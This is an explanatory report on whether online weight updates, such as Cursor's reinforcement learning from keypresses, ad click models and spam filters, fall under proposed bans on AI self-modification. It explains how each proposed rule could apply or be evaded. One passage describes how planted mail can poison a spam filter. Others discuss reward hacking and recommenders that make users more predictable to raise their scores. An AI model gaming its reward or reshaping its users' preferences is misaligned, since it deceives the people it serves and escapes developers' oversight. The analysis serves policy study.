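# Online weight updates from deployment data as prohibited AI self-modification

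## What changes when a deployed model learns

An online weight update changes the internal numbers of an AI model while it is in service. The company that runs the model computes the change from records of the model's use and applies it soon after, sometimes within hours. Recommendation feeds, spam filters and some coding assistants learn in roughly this way. Several proposals for governing advanced AI would forbid AI systems from improving or modifying themselves, though their wording differs considerably. Whether such a ban would cover online weight updates depends on what counts as a modification and what counts as a system modifying itself.

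### Weights, training and inference

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight, and the weights largely determine the model's output for a given input. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses the slightly broader term "parameters" for the weights and a few other learned numbers, but the two terms are nearly interchangeable for questions about bans. A checkpoint is one saved version of a model's weights.

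Training sets the weights. A training program runs the model on an example and expresses how bad the output was as a single number, the loss. It then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would push the loss up or down, and how steeply. That list of slopes is the gradient, and the update follows from it:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The update has a minus sign because the gradient points towards higher loss. The developers choose the step size, which is a small number. If a weight is 2, its slope is 3 and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 1.97. A training run repeats this an enormous number of times. The first and largest stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. Later stages apply the same kind of update to narrower data. In reinforcement learning, one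 of these later stages, the program has no correct answer to compare with the model's output, so it uses a reward, which is a score for that output.

Inference is the use of a model after training. The computer reads the weights but does not change them, so the checkpoint is the same after a million questions as it was before. When a chatbot appears to remember a remark from ten minutes ago, the surrounding software has usually included the earlier conversation in the input.

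An experiment in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares training facts into a model's weights with supplying them in its prompt. The researchers train a model on twenty facts, one after another. Training on fact *i* changes the weights by Δ<sub>i</sub>, from θ<sub>i−1</sub> to θ<sub>i</sub>. The test question leaves the fact out, so any knowledge of it in the answer must come from the weights. For comparison, the original model, with weights θ<sub>0</sub>, gets the fact in its prompt along with the question. A user might see the same correct answer either way. Each update changes weights that earlier updates have already altered, so a long series of small updates can move a model far from the version that was first tested, which matters for any rule about updates.

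Developers mostly keep training and inference separate. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) describe today's agents (AI systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps) as built on models whose weights are fixed at deployment and rarely, if ever, change afterwards. They say this is because training infrastructure is expensive, new training can erase old abilities, and every update requires new evaluations and safety checks. A company that updates weights online has to deal with these problems repeatedly.

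### From a keypress to a new checkpoint

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has described its model updates in enough detail to trace one from start to finish. Its Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit and shows a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Five steps lead from that keypress to a change in the model's behaviour, similar to those that *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes for another Cursor model.

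| Step | What happens | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record | The model offers a suggestion, the programmer accepts or ignores it, and the editor logs both | The model, the user and the logging software |
| 2. Score | A reward rule turns the programmer's response into a number | Software applying a rule that developers wrote |
| 3. Compute | A training program works out the gradient and produces new weights | The training program, on settings that developers chose |
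| 4. Test | Evaluation software runs the new checkpoint on standard tasks to see whether it has got worse | The evaluation software, then developers or a threshold they set |
| 5. Release | The company's servers switch to the new checkpoint | Deployment software, on the company's authority |

Scoring turns a user's response to a suggestion into a number. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified version of the rule used for Cursor Tab, with a reward of 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average, or *p* − 0.25, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.25. The developers chose these rewards because they wanted suggestions to appear only when users had at least a one-in-four chance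 of accepting them.

A toy model with a single weight *w* illustrates how the computing step uses such a score. The weight sets the probability *q* of showing a suggestion, with *q* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−w</sup>), so at *w* = 0 the model shows the suggestion half the time. Cursor's method, a policy gradient method, makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. After a shown suggestion, *w* changes by step size × reward × (1 − *q*). With a step size of 0.1, one acceptance (reward 0.75) raises *w* by 0.1 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.0375, and *q* goes from 50% to about 50.9%. One rejection (reward −0.25) lowers *w* by 0.0125, and *q* drops to about 49.7%. Three rejections therefore cancel one acceptance, which is the one-in-four threshold again. The formula is the ordinary gradient update with the sign reversed, because the program is now raising a reward instead of lowering a loss.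 The real model has far more weights and serves more than 400 million requests a day.

Releasing a new checkpoint also starts the next update, because the method requires on-policy data, meaning data generated by the same version of the model that is being trained. Once an update changes the weights, the existing data comes from an older version, so the company has to deploy the new checkpoint to users to collect more.

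The model's only roles are to produce the suggestion in step 1 and take the tests in step 4. It does not pick the records, write the reward rule, set the step size, start the training run or approve the result. The code editor's loop is therefore mostly open by the measure that *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls "loop closure", which is how far a system itself generates tasks, obtains feedback, proposes and selects updates, and commits them without outside intervention.

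*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes three arrangements by who validates each change. In a "human-in-the-loop" system, a person reviews every change. In a "human-on-the-loop" system, the improvement signal arrives automatically, but a person audits outcomes and controls deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its improvements with no human review. If a company replaces the engineer who checks test results before each release with a fixed pass mark, the process moves towards a closed loop, even though what the model does has not changed. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of learning in robots, separates automation, which concerns who makes each decision, from learning, which concerns whether experience changes that decision.

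Whether an update counts as self-modification therefore depends largely on what "the system" includes. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. If the system is only the Tab model, an outside program modifies it, but if it also includes the logging, training and release software, and that software runs unattended, the system modifies itself.

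In the right-hand column of the table, "a rule that developers wrote" may also increasingly mean a rule that a model drafted and a developer approved. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes present-day agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, and leaves agents that build and train models to a future stage. Chen and colleagues cite the essay's figure that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026.

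### Forms of learning in service

Reinforcement learning from user behaviour, as in the code editor, scores a model's outputs by what users did next and uses those scores to update one set of weights that all users share. A personal adapter is a small set of extra weights trained for one user or organisation and added to a larger model whose own weights don't change (the frozen base). Rolling continual pretraining repeatedly resumes a language model's general training on newly collected text. Updates during inference, or test-time training, change weights while the model works on a particular query or session, with no separate training phase.

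Test-time updates and new shared checkpoints differ in how long the change lasts and how many people it reaches. Chen and colleagues note that test-time updates last for a session. A new shared checkpoint stays in use until the next one replaces it.

### Three tests a ban could use

A ban on self-modification needs a way to tell a modified system from an unmodified one. Under a *weight-change test*, a system counts as modified when its weights change. Anyone with access to the checkpoints can apply this test by comparing the files.

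Under a *training-signal test*, a system counts as modifying itself when its own outputs supply the training signal, meaning the data and scores that determine which way the training program moves the weights. An inspector would look at steps 1 and 2 of the chain. Data and scores can have different origins. In the code editor, the data are the model's own suggestions, but the scores come from users through a rule that developers wrote. A ban would have to specify whether supplying only one of the two counts as self-modification.

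A *capability-gain test* counts a change only if it raises what the system can do by more than a set amount. It uses evidence from step 4 and requires an agreed measurement and baseline. The baseline is easy to get wrong. If each checkpoint is compared only with the one before it, a hundred successive gains of half a percent would each fall under a one percent limit but add up to a gain of about 65%.

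The tests give different results for a customer-service agent that Tablan and colleagues built with their own company's memory product. The agent handles simulated bank customers and can search about 700 policy documents. Its model is frozen. After each conversation, the agent reviews what happened and writes a short when-then rule into an external store, which it can search the next time. In one version it learns only whether it succeeded, and in another it also receives the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The agent attempts each of the 97 tasks four times. With Mistral Large as the model, the success rate rose to 1.6 times that of an agent without memory in the first version and 2.6 times in the second. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised the success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%.

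The weight-change test would detect no change, because no weights changed. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) supports that conclusion about the model, arguing that improvement after a system stores a new skill in memory does not show that the model has learned. In a capability-gain test on Mistral Large, both versions would exceed a limit of, say, 50%, but partly because the tasks repeat. A regulator who measured the same agent on unfamiliar tasks might find a much smaller gain.

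The training-signal test does not apply if read strictly, because no training takes place. If it is read broadly enough to cover stored lessons, it best fits the first version, where the agent works out its own lesson from its conversation and a single bit of outside information. It fits the second version less well because the right answer comes from outside, even though that version has the larger gain.

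### New weights or a new way of learning

None of the three tests distinguishes between a system that receives new weights from a fixed learning procedure and one that can rewrite the procedure. Theorists of self-improvement treat this difference as basic. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) describe a learner by five components: its update rule, the family of functions it can express, its architecture, the computing machinery and memory it runs on, and the filter that decides which changes to try and approve. They call existing techniques such as reinforcement learning, adapters and continual learning "partial self-modification" because some surrounding framework stays fixed. Under full self-modification, the system could change all five components, including the rule for approving the next change.

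Their worked example is a program that sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. Ordinary training adjusts the polynomial's coefficients, its weights, and leaves all five components alone. The program might also swap one update rule for another, which changes how it searches among the same polynomials. Or it might raise the polynomial's degree whenever that improves its score, which changes what it can express. This is harmless if the degree has a ceiling, but without one, every increase can look like progress until the program can fit anything. Given 20 distinct points, a polynomial of degree 19 can match any pattern of labels, including random ones, so a perfect score on those points is no evidence that the program will classify a twenty-first correctly.

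Wang and colleagues prove the general result that a self-modifying learner keeps the standard guarantee of learning from limited data if and only if the whole family of functions it could reach through its own changes has a fixed bound on its capacity (roughly, its flexibility). The proof assumes that examples are independent draws from one unchanging source. Deployment data often break that assumption because users react to what the model shows them, so the theorem does not establish that a series of online updates is safe. It does explain why a fixed update procedure and one the model chooses for itself need separate treatment.

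Other writers draw the line slightly differently. Chen and colleagues base it on the evaluator, the mechanism that defines "better". Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, while open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement. Nearly all the work they surveyed is bounded. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes a learner, which improves under a fixed recipe, from an improver, which revises the recipe and may be a person, a fixed rule or a learned component. It also proposes a check on claims of recursion. An improver revises itself using what it has learned, then makes the same revision with that knowledge frozen. To pass, the first result must beat both the second and the original improver. The check doesn't apply to the code editor, because the improver there is the team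 of engineers who wrote the reward rule.

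## What proposed bans say about AI that improves itself

Most proposals to ban self-improving AI don't distinguish between giving a system new weights and changing how it learns. They were mainly meant to address AI that does the work of AI researchers, but several contain short rules in general language. Such a rule can cover a code editor that learns from keypresses, even if it wasn't written with code editors in mind. Whether it does depends on a few words that vary a lot between proposals.

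### The Beijing red line

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings about extreme risks from AI. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five limits as a basis for international coordination. The first rules out any AI with the ability to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The limit also covers "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

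A company could run a loop like Cursor's without human supervision, with software releasing every checkpoint that reaches a fixed score. Four words in the red line each have two plausible readings when applied to such an update.

| Word | Reading that allows the update | Reading that forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| itself | The system is the model, and a separate program changes it | The system includes the training and release software, so it changes part of itself |
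| improve | To gain a new or much stronger ability | To score higher on any measure, such as how often users accept suggestions |
| approval | A manager approved the whole process when it began | A person must approve each new checkpoint |
| assistance | Developers wrote the reward rule and users supply the responses | A person must work on this particular update |

The red line requires both approval and assistance, so an update breaks it if the system improves itself and either one is missing. "Itself" and "improve" must therefore both have the forbidding reading, along with at least one of "approval" and "assistance", which is true of three of the sixteen combinations of readings. If each checkpoint counts as a new AI system, the red line's second sentence raises the number to six, because similar ability is then enough and the meaning of "improve" no longer matters. The sixteen combinations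 aren't equally plausible, but every one that forbids the update needs the broad reading of "itself".

The word "improve" is also hard to apply in practice. A model that learns to hold back unwanted suggestions gets better at its job without gaining any new ability. The company also can't tell whether an update is an improvement until it has computed and tested it. If the new checkpoint is worse, the system has not improved itself under any reading, even though the same unattended loop produced it.

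Under the stricter reading of "approval", each checkpoint needs its own approval, so a company that releases one every six hours would need 1,460 approvals a year. A reviewer with that workload would probably approve each checkpoint after glancing at a test summary. The word "explicit" means that silence doesn't count as approval, but a signed policy covering a year of updates is also explicit.

"Assistance" is harder to interpret. It presumably means that a system should be unable to improve without people's help. Users help the code editor in a sense, because the loop stops without their keypresses. But if keypresses count as assistance, then a far more capable system that redesigned itself using feedback from a million users would also have human assistance. Counting keypresses would therefore spare ordinary products but weaken the rule in the case it was most meant to cover.

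Other parts of the statement point towards a narrow meaning. IDAIS listed the limit under "Autonomous Replication or Improvement" and linked it to loss of control as AI approaches or surpasses human intelligence. The limit also applies to what a system is able to do. A coding agent with access to a laboratory's training cluster might be able to start training its own successor, and it would then breach the limit even if it had never tried. Cursor's Tab model, by contrast, can't start a training run. The scientists also called for methods to make the red lines testable before any system came close to crossing them, so they evidently didn't regard the wording as finished. They wanted developers to carry the burden of proof, through evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

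### *A Narrow Path* and "found systems"

ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a plan called *A Narrow Path* in 2024. Its first phase aims to stop anyone from developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more powerful than people, for 20 years. The plan treats self-improvement as a danger in its own right. So does a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, which discusses self-improvement separately from AI whose behaviour nobody can bound in advance.

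One of the plan's conditions is that no AIs should improve other AIs. ControlAI limited this to "found systems", meaning systems that come from mathematical optimisation instead of human programming. The Tab model is a clear example. A payroll program or a chess engine with hand-written rules falls outside the definition.

According to the plan, this limit made the condition much less burdensome because it exempted most harmless software. A critic asked whether the definition would cover ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system, since they all use weights produced by gradient descent. If so, the critic thought the policy was still fairly onerous.

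The critic is right about which systems the definition covers. Recommendation feeds, modern spam filters and code editors mostly rely on found systems. The authors have a partial answer, though, because the condition only restricts these systems from improving other AIs. A network that sorts holiday photos is a found system, but it doesn't improve other AIs, so the condition doesn't affect it. This answer was more persuasive in 2024 than it is now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, including code used to build later models.

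For online updates, whether the condition applies depends on which component does the improving. Cursor's loop uses ordinary training software and a hand-written reward rule, so on a strict reading no found system improves another. If the company replaced the rule with a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict what users will like, one found system would supply the scores that change another's weights. The condition would then plausibly apply, even though users might notice no difference. It works much like a training-signal test, except that it covers signals from any AI, not just the model in training.

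ControlAI's brief for governments, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, contains two versions of the prohibition. The summary refers to "autonomous self-improvement". The detailed list includes a rule that AI systems must not build or improve other AI systems, "particularly those not directly written by humans". The word "particularly" emphasizes such systems without limiting the rule to them, so the ban could also cover hand-written systems.

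A ban on autonomous self-improvement and a ban on AI improving other AI can lead to opposite results for the same system. An unattended loop that uses a hand-written reward rule might count as autonomous self-improvement, but no AI improves another in it. If the loop instead uses a learned reward model and an engineer reviews every update, one AI helps improve another, but the process isn't autonomous.

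Under ControlAI's scheme, developers need a licence to train a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (arithmetic operations), but the prohibitions apply to smaller models as well. A regulator could revoke an offender's licences, delete its AI systems and pursue criminal charges. The scheme is much more lenient towards modified models. Developers who build applications on a licensed model need a further licence, but approval is automatic if the application passes a capability-gain test, meaning that it brings no significant upgrade in capability. A routine online update might therefore get automatic approval as a modification, or it might count as AI improving AI and lead to the deletion of the product. The brief has no rule for deciding which treatment applies.

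Some critics of *A Narrow Path* doubted that the condition was worth having. One suspected that it would add little protection to the plan's other conditions and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. Online updates illustrate this dilemma, since a version strict enough to count every AI contribution would cover many ordinary products, while one that exempted anything a human had signed off on would let laboratories continue much as before. Another critic argued that monitoring large data centres would not easily stop improvements in algorithms. The same problem would arise with small updates, which a company can compute on modest hardware.

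### Bills in Congress

In September 2026, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, gave CNBC a summary of a planned Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, describes the bill's contents for the technology site TNW, which had not seen the text. The reported wording is a journalist's account of a summary, so it can't be read as closely as the Beijing statement.

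The bill would reportedly ban models that recursively self-improve. It would also ban models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. Both bans would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency has approved the activity.

The word "recursively" probably excludes most online updates. In its usual sense, recursive improvement makes a system better at producing the next improvement. Each checkpoint of Cursor's Tab model supplies data for the next one, but improving the model doesn't make it better at training its successor. A court or regulator with a looser definition might still consider this loop recursive because the output of each round feeds the next.

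The term "core objectives" is also ambiguous. If it means the reward rule, developers set that rule and the update doesn't change it. But training can also produce reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the reward was meant to measure. If the term means whatever the model has learned to pursue in practice, any update might change its core objectives. Even then, the training program makes the change, so whether the system has modified itself depends on whether that program counts as part of the system.

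For a frontier company that updates its models often, the bill's licensing rules could matter more than the ban. The new agency would license the training and deployment of models, focusing on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Employees who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties. A company that released four checkpoints a day would need four licences a day if each licence covered one checkpoint, but it could keep updating within agreed limits if a licence covered a procedure. Khanna has called the danger a "civilizational extinction risk" and, according to Stan, based the bill on talks with AI safety nonprofits. Nothing in the reported summary suggests that product personalisation was a concern.

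The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill whose text is public, bans nothing. It uses the phrase "self-improving" only in its title and does not define it. Its provisions concern AI that can "autonomously facilitate or conduct research on or development of" an AI system. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, sponsor the bill. MeriTalk traces it to a press release of August 29, and PolicyRisk lists it as H.R. 10180, with the status "introduced".

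The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards, to track trends in AI's ability to do AI research. When NIST agreed to test a frontier model before deployment, it would have to evaluate the model for that ability. The agreement would also have to let NIST ask how much AI had contributed to building the model, and for an estimate of how much of this work went ahead "without human review". The bill would stop NIST's director from signing an agreement without these terms, but it wouldn't force a developer to sign one.

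*Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a release from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, describes laboratories that use their own systems to run experiments, write code and drive research. In it, Whitesides warns about what happens when people "let machines train machines". The release presents the bill as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development.

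An online update could still fall within the wording, because "facilitate" is broad and a model whose answers become training data arguably facilitates its own development. But the developer would only have to answer a question about it. An overbroad definition does much less harm in a disclosure rule than in a ban with criminal penalties, and it might even help a regulator learn how common this kind of training is.

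A more serious gap in the bill is that its evaluations take place before deployment, while online updates change a model afterwards. A laboratory could submit one checkpoint for testing and be running a noticeably different one a month later. Unless NIST treated the later checkpoint as a new frontier system, the agreement would not require another evaluation.

S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill from 2025, also addresses automated research. It calls for a federal plan that would summarise test results on several dangerous capabilities, including "automated AI development capabilities", self-replication and scheming.

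### California's December bills

Two California state senators introduced bills on December 7, 2026, the opening day of the new legislative session. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reports that one of Jerry McNerney's bills would temporarily pause recursive self-improvement, which it explains as AI improving itself without human intervention. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a temporary moratorium on "self-improving artificial intelligence".

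Neither phrase is a statutory definition, and the difference between them would matter to companies whose AI learns from users. A moratorium on all self-improving AI could cover an unattended spam filter, while a pause on recursive self-improvement probably wouldn't. If the law used Focal News's phrase about human intervention, a company might escape it by having an engineer approve each release, even with almost no review. Another McNerney measure would require continuous human oversight of AI development by outside evaluators, which might make that approval more meaningful.

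Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act would instead regulate computing power. The Office of Senator Josh Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* describes the bill's aim as making AI safety keep pace with innovation, and CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* calls its restrictions "speed limits". Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories can devote to recursive self-improvement. The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter.

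Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that the office could delay or limit a laboratory's internal use of models that automate AI research, but only after making regulatory findings and considering less burdensome options. The news accounts differ slightly on how automatic the caps would be but agree on what they would target. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who appeared with Becker, described a cycle in which companies use AI to train new AI, speeding up both the technology and its dangers. The bill covers so few developers that a company like Cursor would probably fall outside it.

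The five large laboratories would also have to publish monthly reports on how they divide computing power between risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers. With online learning, the same computing can fall under both of the last two categories. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a laboratory uses computing power to generate the model's trial answers and to turn scores into new weights. If the first takes 100 units and the second takes 50, all 150 would normally count as research and development. If the model's answers to customers serve as the trial answers instead, the laboratory could report 100 units as serving customers and only 50 as research and development.

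A cap on research computing might therefore encourage a laboratory to do more of its training on live users. The bill's sponsors presumably don't want that, because it would move experiments from a test environment into a public product. The independent verification requirement could help, but only if the verifiers had a rule for requests that serve both research and users.

### How autonomous is too autonomous?

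Legal theorists' standard example of this kind of problem is the philosopher H. L. A. Hart's rule banning "vehicles" from a park. The Institute for Law & AI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* explains that the word stands in for some further purpose, such as protecting pedestrians or keeping the air clean. The institute uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a rule, as people interpret and enforce it, fails to achieve its purpose.

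In most of these proposals, "self-improvement" is like "vehicles" in a rule banning vehicles from a park: what it covers depends on the danger the rule is meant to prevent. The Whitesides-Harrigan and Becker bills target AI that does AI research, while IDAIS and ControlAI worry about systems that escape human control as they grow more capable. Retraining a spam filter on yesterday's mail contributes little to either danger. Online updates to a frontier model are a harder case, because its abilities could grow after the last safety test without any AI having done research, and a ban aimed at automated research could miss this.

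In a debate over a 2025 call for international red lines on AI, a defender of the call argued for a red line on self-improvement because it would stop the precursors of a superintelligent system. A sceptic replied that laboratories already use AI to write code, help design hardware, run evaluations and score other models' answers. Even ordinary training could count as a kind of self-improvement, so perhaps the line would have to cover only fully autonomous improvement. But then a laboratory could keep one person in the process to rubber-stamp the AI's decisions, which might barely slow it down.

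The sceptic considered measuring how autonomous a laboratory's research is and allowing only "somewhat autonomous" work, but doubted that any threshold would do more than delay superintelligence. The sceptic instead proposed limiting capability directly, using a benchmark of long real-world tasks such as running a small business or managing a software project. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September 2026, with Representative Greg Casar as a sponsor, comes closer to this approach. According to MeriTalk, it would permanently ban systems that surpass human intelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets safety rules. A draft treaty on superintelligence relies on training computation instead.

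A capability limit would still allow spam filters and remove the need to decide what "itself" means. But a test may detect a dangerous ability only after the laboratory has built a model that has it, which is why the call's defender wanted an earlier line. A benchmark can also miss abilities that its designers didn't think to test.

The rubber-stamp objection is strong, and autonomy is also not a very good measure of danger. A spam filter that retrains every night unsupervised is more autonomous than a laboratory where researchers direct thousands of AI agents to design the next frontier model, so a ban based on autonomy alone would cover the filter before the laboratory. The House bill partly avoids this problem by combining autonomy with a subject, AI research and development. A regulator would still have to decide whether a model "facilitates" its own development when it produces the answers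 that its users then score.

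## Ad ranking, recommendation and spam filtering

Companies were training models on live user behaviour long before anyone drafted the bans described above. Search engines do this to choose advertisements, video apps to fill their feeds, and mail programs to filter spam. It is the oldest and largest use of learning during deployment, and the obvious precedent for anyone who thinks a ban on changing weights would be absurd.

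### Predicting clicks

When someone searches on Google, an auction decides which ads appear and in what order. It depends partly on an estimate of how likely the person is to click on each ad. McMahan, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Ad Click Prediction*, described the model that produced those estimates. It was a logistic regression, which is much simpler than a modern neural network. Each feature of a search, such as a word in the query or in the ad, has one weight. The computer adds up the weights of the features that are present and converts the total, *s*, into a probability:

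p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−s</sup>)

The system then observes what the person does. With *y* = 1 for a click and *y* = 0 for no click, every feature that was present gets the same correction:

new weight = old weight − step size × (p − y)

This is the ordinary gradient update, since p − y is the slope of the loss. Suppose three features are present, with weights of −3, 0.6 and 0.4. The weights add up to −2, so the model predicts an 11.9% chance of a click. With a step size of 0.1, a click adds 0.088 to each weight, and the prediction for the same search rises to 15.0%. If the person doesn't click, each weight loses 0.012 and the prediction falls to 11.5%. A click moves the weights much further, but clicks are rarer, and the two effects balance when the prediction matches the real click rate. Unlike Cursor's update, which makes a model repeat whatever earned a reward, this one only makes a forecast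 more accurate. The auction's rules determine how the forecast is used.

Google's model had billions of weights and made many billions of predictions a day. A typical search involved only a few hundred features, so each click changed a tiny part of the model. McMahan and colleagues compare choosing step sizes to estimating the bias of ten coins when some are flipped far more often than others. The step size should shrink for a coin with thousands of flips and stay large for one with three. Giving each weight its own step size, which adjusted automatically, cut the model's ranking error by 11.2%, when Google considered even a 1% cut large. Other rules added weights for new features. The model's size and step sizes therefore changed without an engineer's involvement, but engineers had written the formulas for both, so the learning procedure stayed fixed.

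Other gains came from people redesigning the model. Engineers at Facebook, which had over 750 million daily users at the time, combined logistic regression with decision trees. These trees sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. The combination beat either method alone by more than 3%, according to *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014).

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, shortened the interval between updates to minutes. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that keeps two copies of its weights, one for training and one for serving users. Most of the weights sit in huge tables with a row of numbers for each user or item. A minute's activity affects few of these rows, so Monolith copies only the changed rows to the serving copy. In the paper's example, 100,000 rows come to about 400 megabytes a minute, while a whole model can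 take up several terabytes. The other weights change more slowly, and Monolith copies them once a day, when traffic is lowest.

Liu and colleagues tested the value of faster updates on a public dataset of ad clicks, using five days of data for initial training and two days to simulate live use. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a random clicked ad above a random unclicked one, so guessing scores 50%. Without updates, the model scored about 79.4%. Updates every five hours raised this to 79.66%, hourly updates to 79.78% and half-hourly updates to 79.80%. Even the slowest schedule gave most of the benefit. In a week-long live test on one of ByteDance's ad models, online training improved AUC by 14.0% to 18.1% over training in batches. The live gain is so much larger that the two experiments probably differed in more than update speed. Perhaps the live batch model was older,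 or live ads changed faster than those in the dataset.

### Spam filters and planted mail

A Bayesian spam filter learns from messages that users have marked as spam or as legitimate. SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads, gave every word a score, which before some smoothing for rare words was:

score = share of spam containing the word ÷ (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

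SpamBayes classified a new message by combining the scores of its most indicative words. Marking a message as spam raised the scores of its words at the next retraining. These scores were learned numbers that determined the filter's output, so they would presumably count as weights under a weight-change test, even though SpamBayes computed no gradient.

Zdziarski (2008) recalled in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?* that most filter developers had trusted Bayesian filters to end their contest with spammers by adapting on their own, but that the two sides kept countering each other's tactics anyway.

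Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley showed in 2008 how a spammer could corrupt a spam filter through the messages it learns from. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words, in one version an entire English dictionary. The recipient marks them as spam, and the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. For example, a word found in 18 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 2 of 5,000 spam messages has a spam score of 0.1. After 101 planted messages containing the word, it appears in 103 of 5,101 spam messages and its score rises to about 0.85.

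With 101 planted messages, or 1% of a training set of 10,000, the filter flagged so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping the filter. The attack was less subtle than the 1% figure suggests, because the planted messages were so long that at 2% they contained six to seven times as many words as all the original mail. The users had still labeled every message correctly, since the planted messages really were spam.

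One defence tested each message before the filter learned from it. It trained small trial filters with and without the message and compared how many legitimate messages they misclassified. This caught every dictionary message and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. But it failed against a targeted attack, in which the planted mail contains words likely to appear in one particular future message, such as a competitor's bid. The trial filters couldn't be tested on a message that had not yet arrived. Cursor's tests of each new checkpoint have the same weakness in principle, since a standard set of tasks can reveal broad damage but miss a narrow fault.

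### Clicks on what the system chose

Spammers supply part of a spam filter's training data, while a recommender influences its own, because users can click only on what it has shown them. An ad with a true click rate of 5%, for example, has about a 36% chance of getting no clicks in its first 20 showings. If its predicted rate then falls below that of an ad correctly predicted at 4%, a system that always shows the ad with the higher prediction will stop showing the better ad. The system then gets no more click data on that ad, so the mistake can last indefinitely. Engineers can prevent this by reserving some space for items with uncertain predictions, but users will then see more things they don't want.

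At large video apps, the system's own choices can make up most of the data. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports that a generative model proposed 57% of the videos people saw on Kwai in Brazil. The model belongs to the OneRec family, built by the Chinese company Kuaishou, and produces recommendations much as a language model produces text.

Kuaishou's engineers measured how much a recommender gains from learning on its own recommendations (*OneRec-V2 Technical Report*, 2025). They based the reward on how long a user watched a video compared with other videos of similar length that the user had watched. Videos in the top quarter of a batch by this measure received +1, videos that the user explicitly disliked received −1, and the training program ignored the rest. One group of models learned only from videos that the company's older recommender had chosen. Another group learned from about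 the same total number of examples, but these also included videos that OneRec had chosen, some of them selected by the model being trained.

| Change from the earlier OneRec, main Kuaishou app | Older recommender's choices only | OneRec's choices included |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent in the app | +0.165% | +0.227% |
| Watch time | +1.054% | +0.648% |
| Videos viewed | −0.901% | +0.716% |
| Comments | −4.982% | +6.392% |

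Watch time rose less with OneRec's own data, but almost every other metric improved, and the report calls the process "self-improvement". Few industrial experiments isolate the effect of training a model on its own outputs so clearly. The model got better partly because of this training, although users still supplied the scores.

A new video has much the same problem as the unlucky ad, because it has no history for a model to learn from. Kuaishou's later system in Brazil added a component with a fixed quota for new videos, and the company's measure for these videos rose by 2.09%.

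### Learners that change their users

A recommender can also improve its score by changing the people it serves. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system rewarded for predicting clicks can either predict better or make its users more predictable. It might drive away people with varied tastes, or feed one interest until it crowds out the others. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* argues that rewards based on real user feedback avoid reward hacking, but those rewards can rise either because a user found better videos or because the user's tastes became easier to satisfy.

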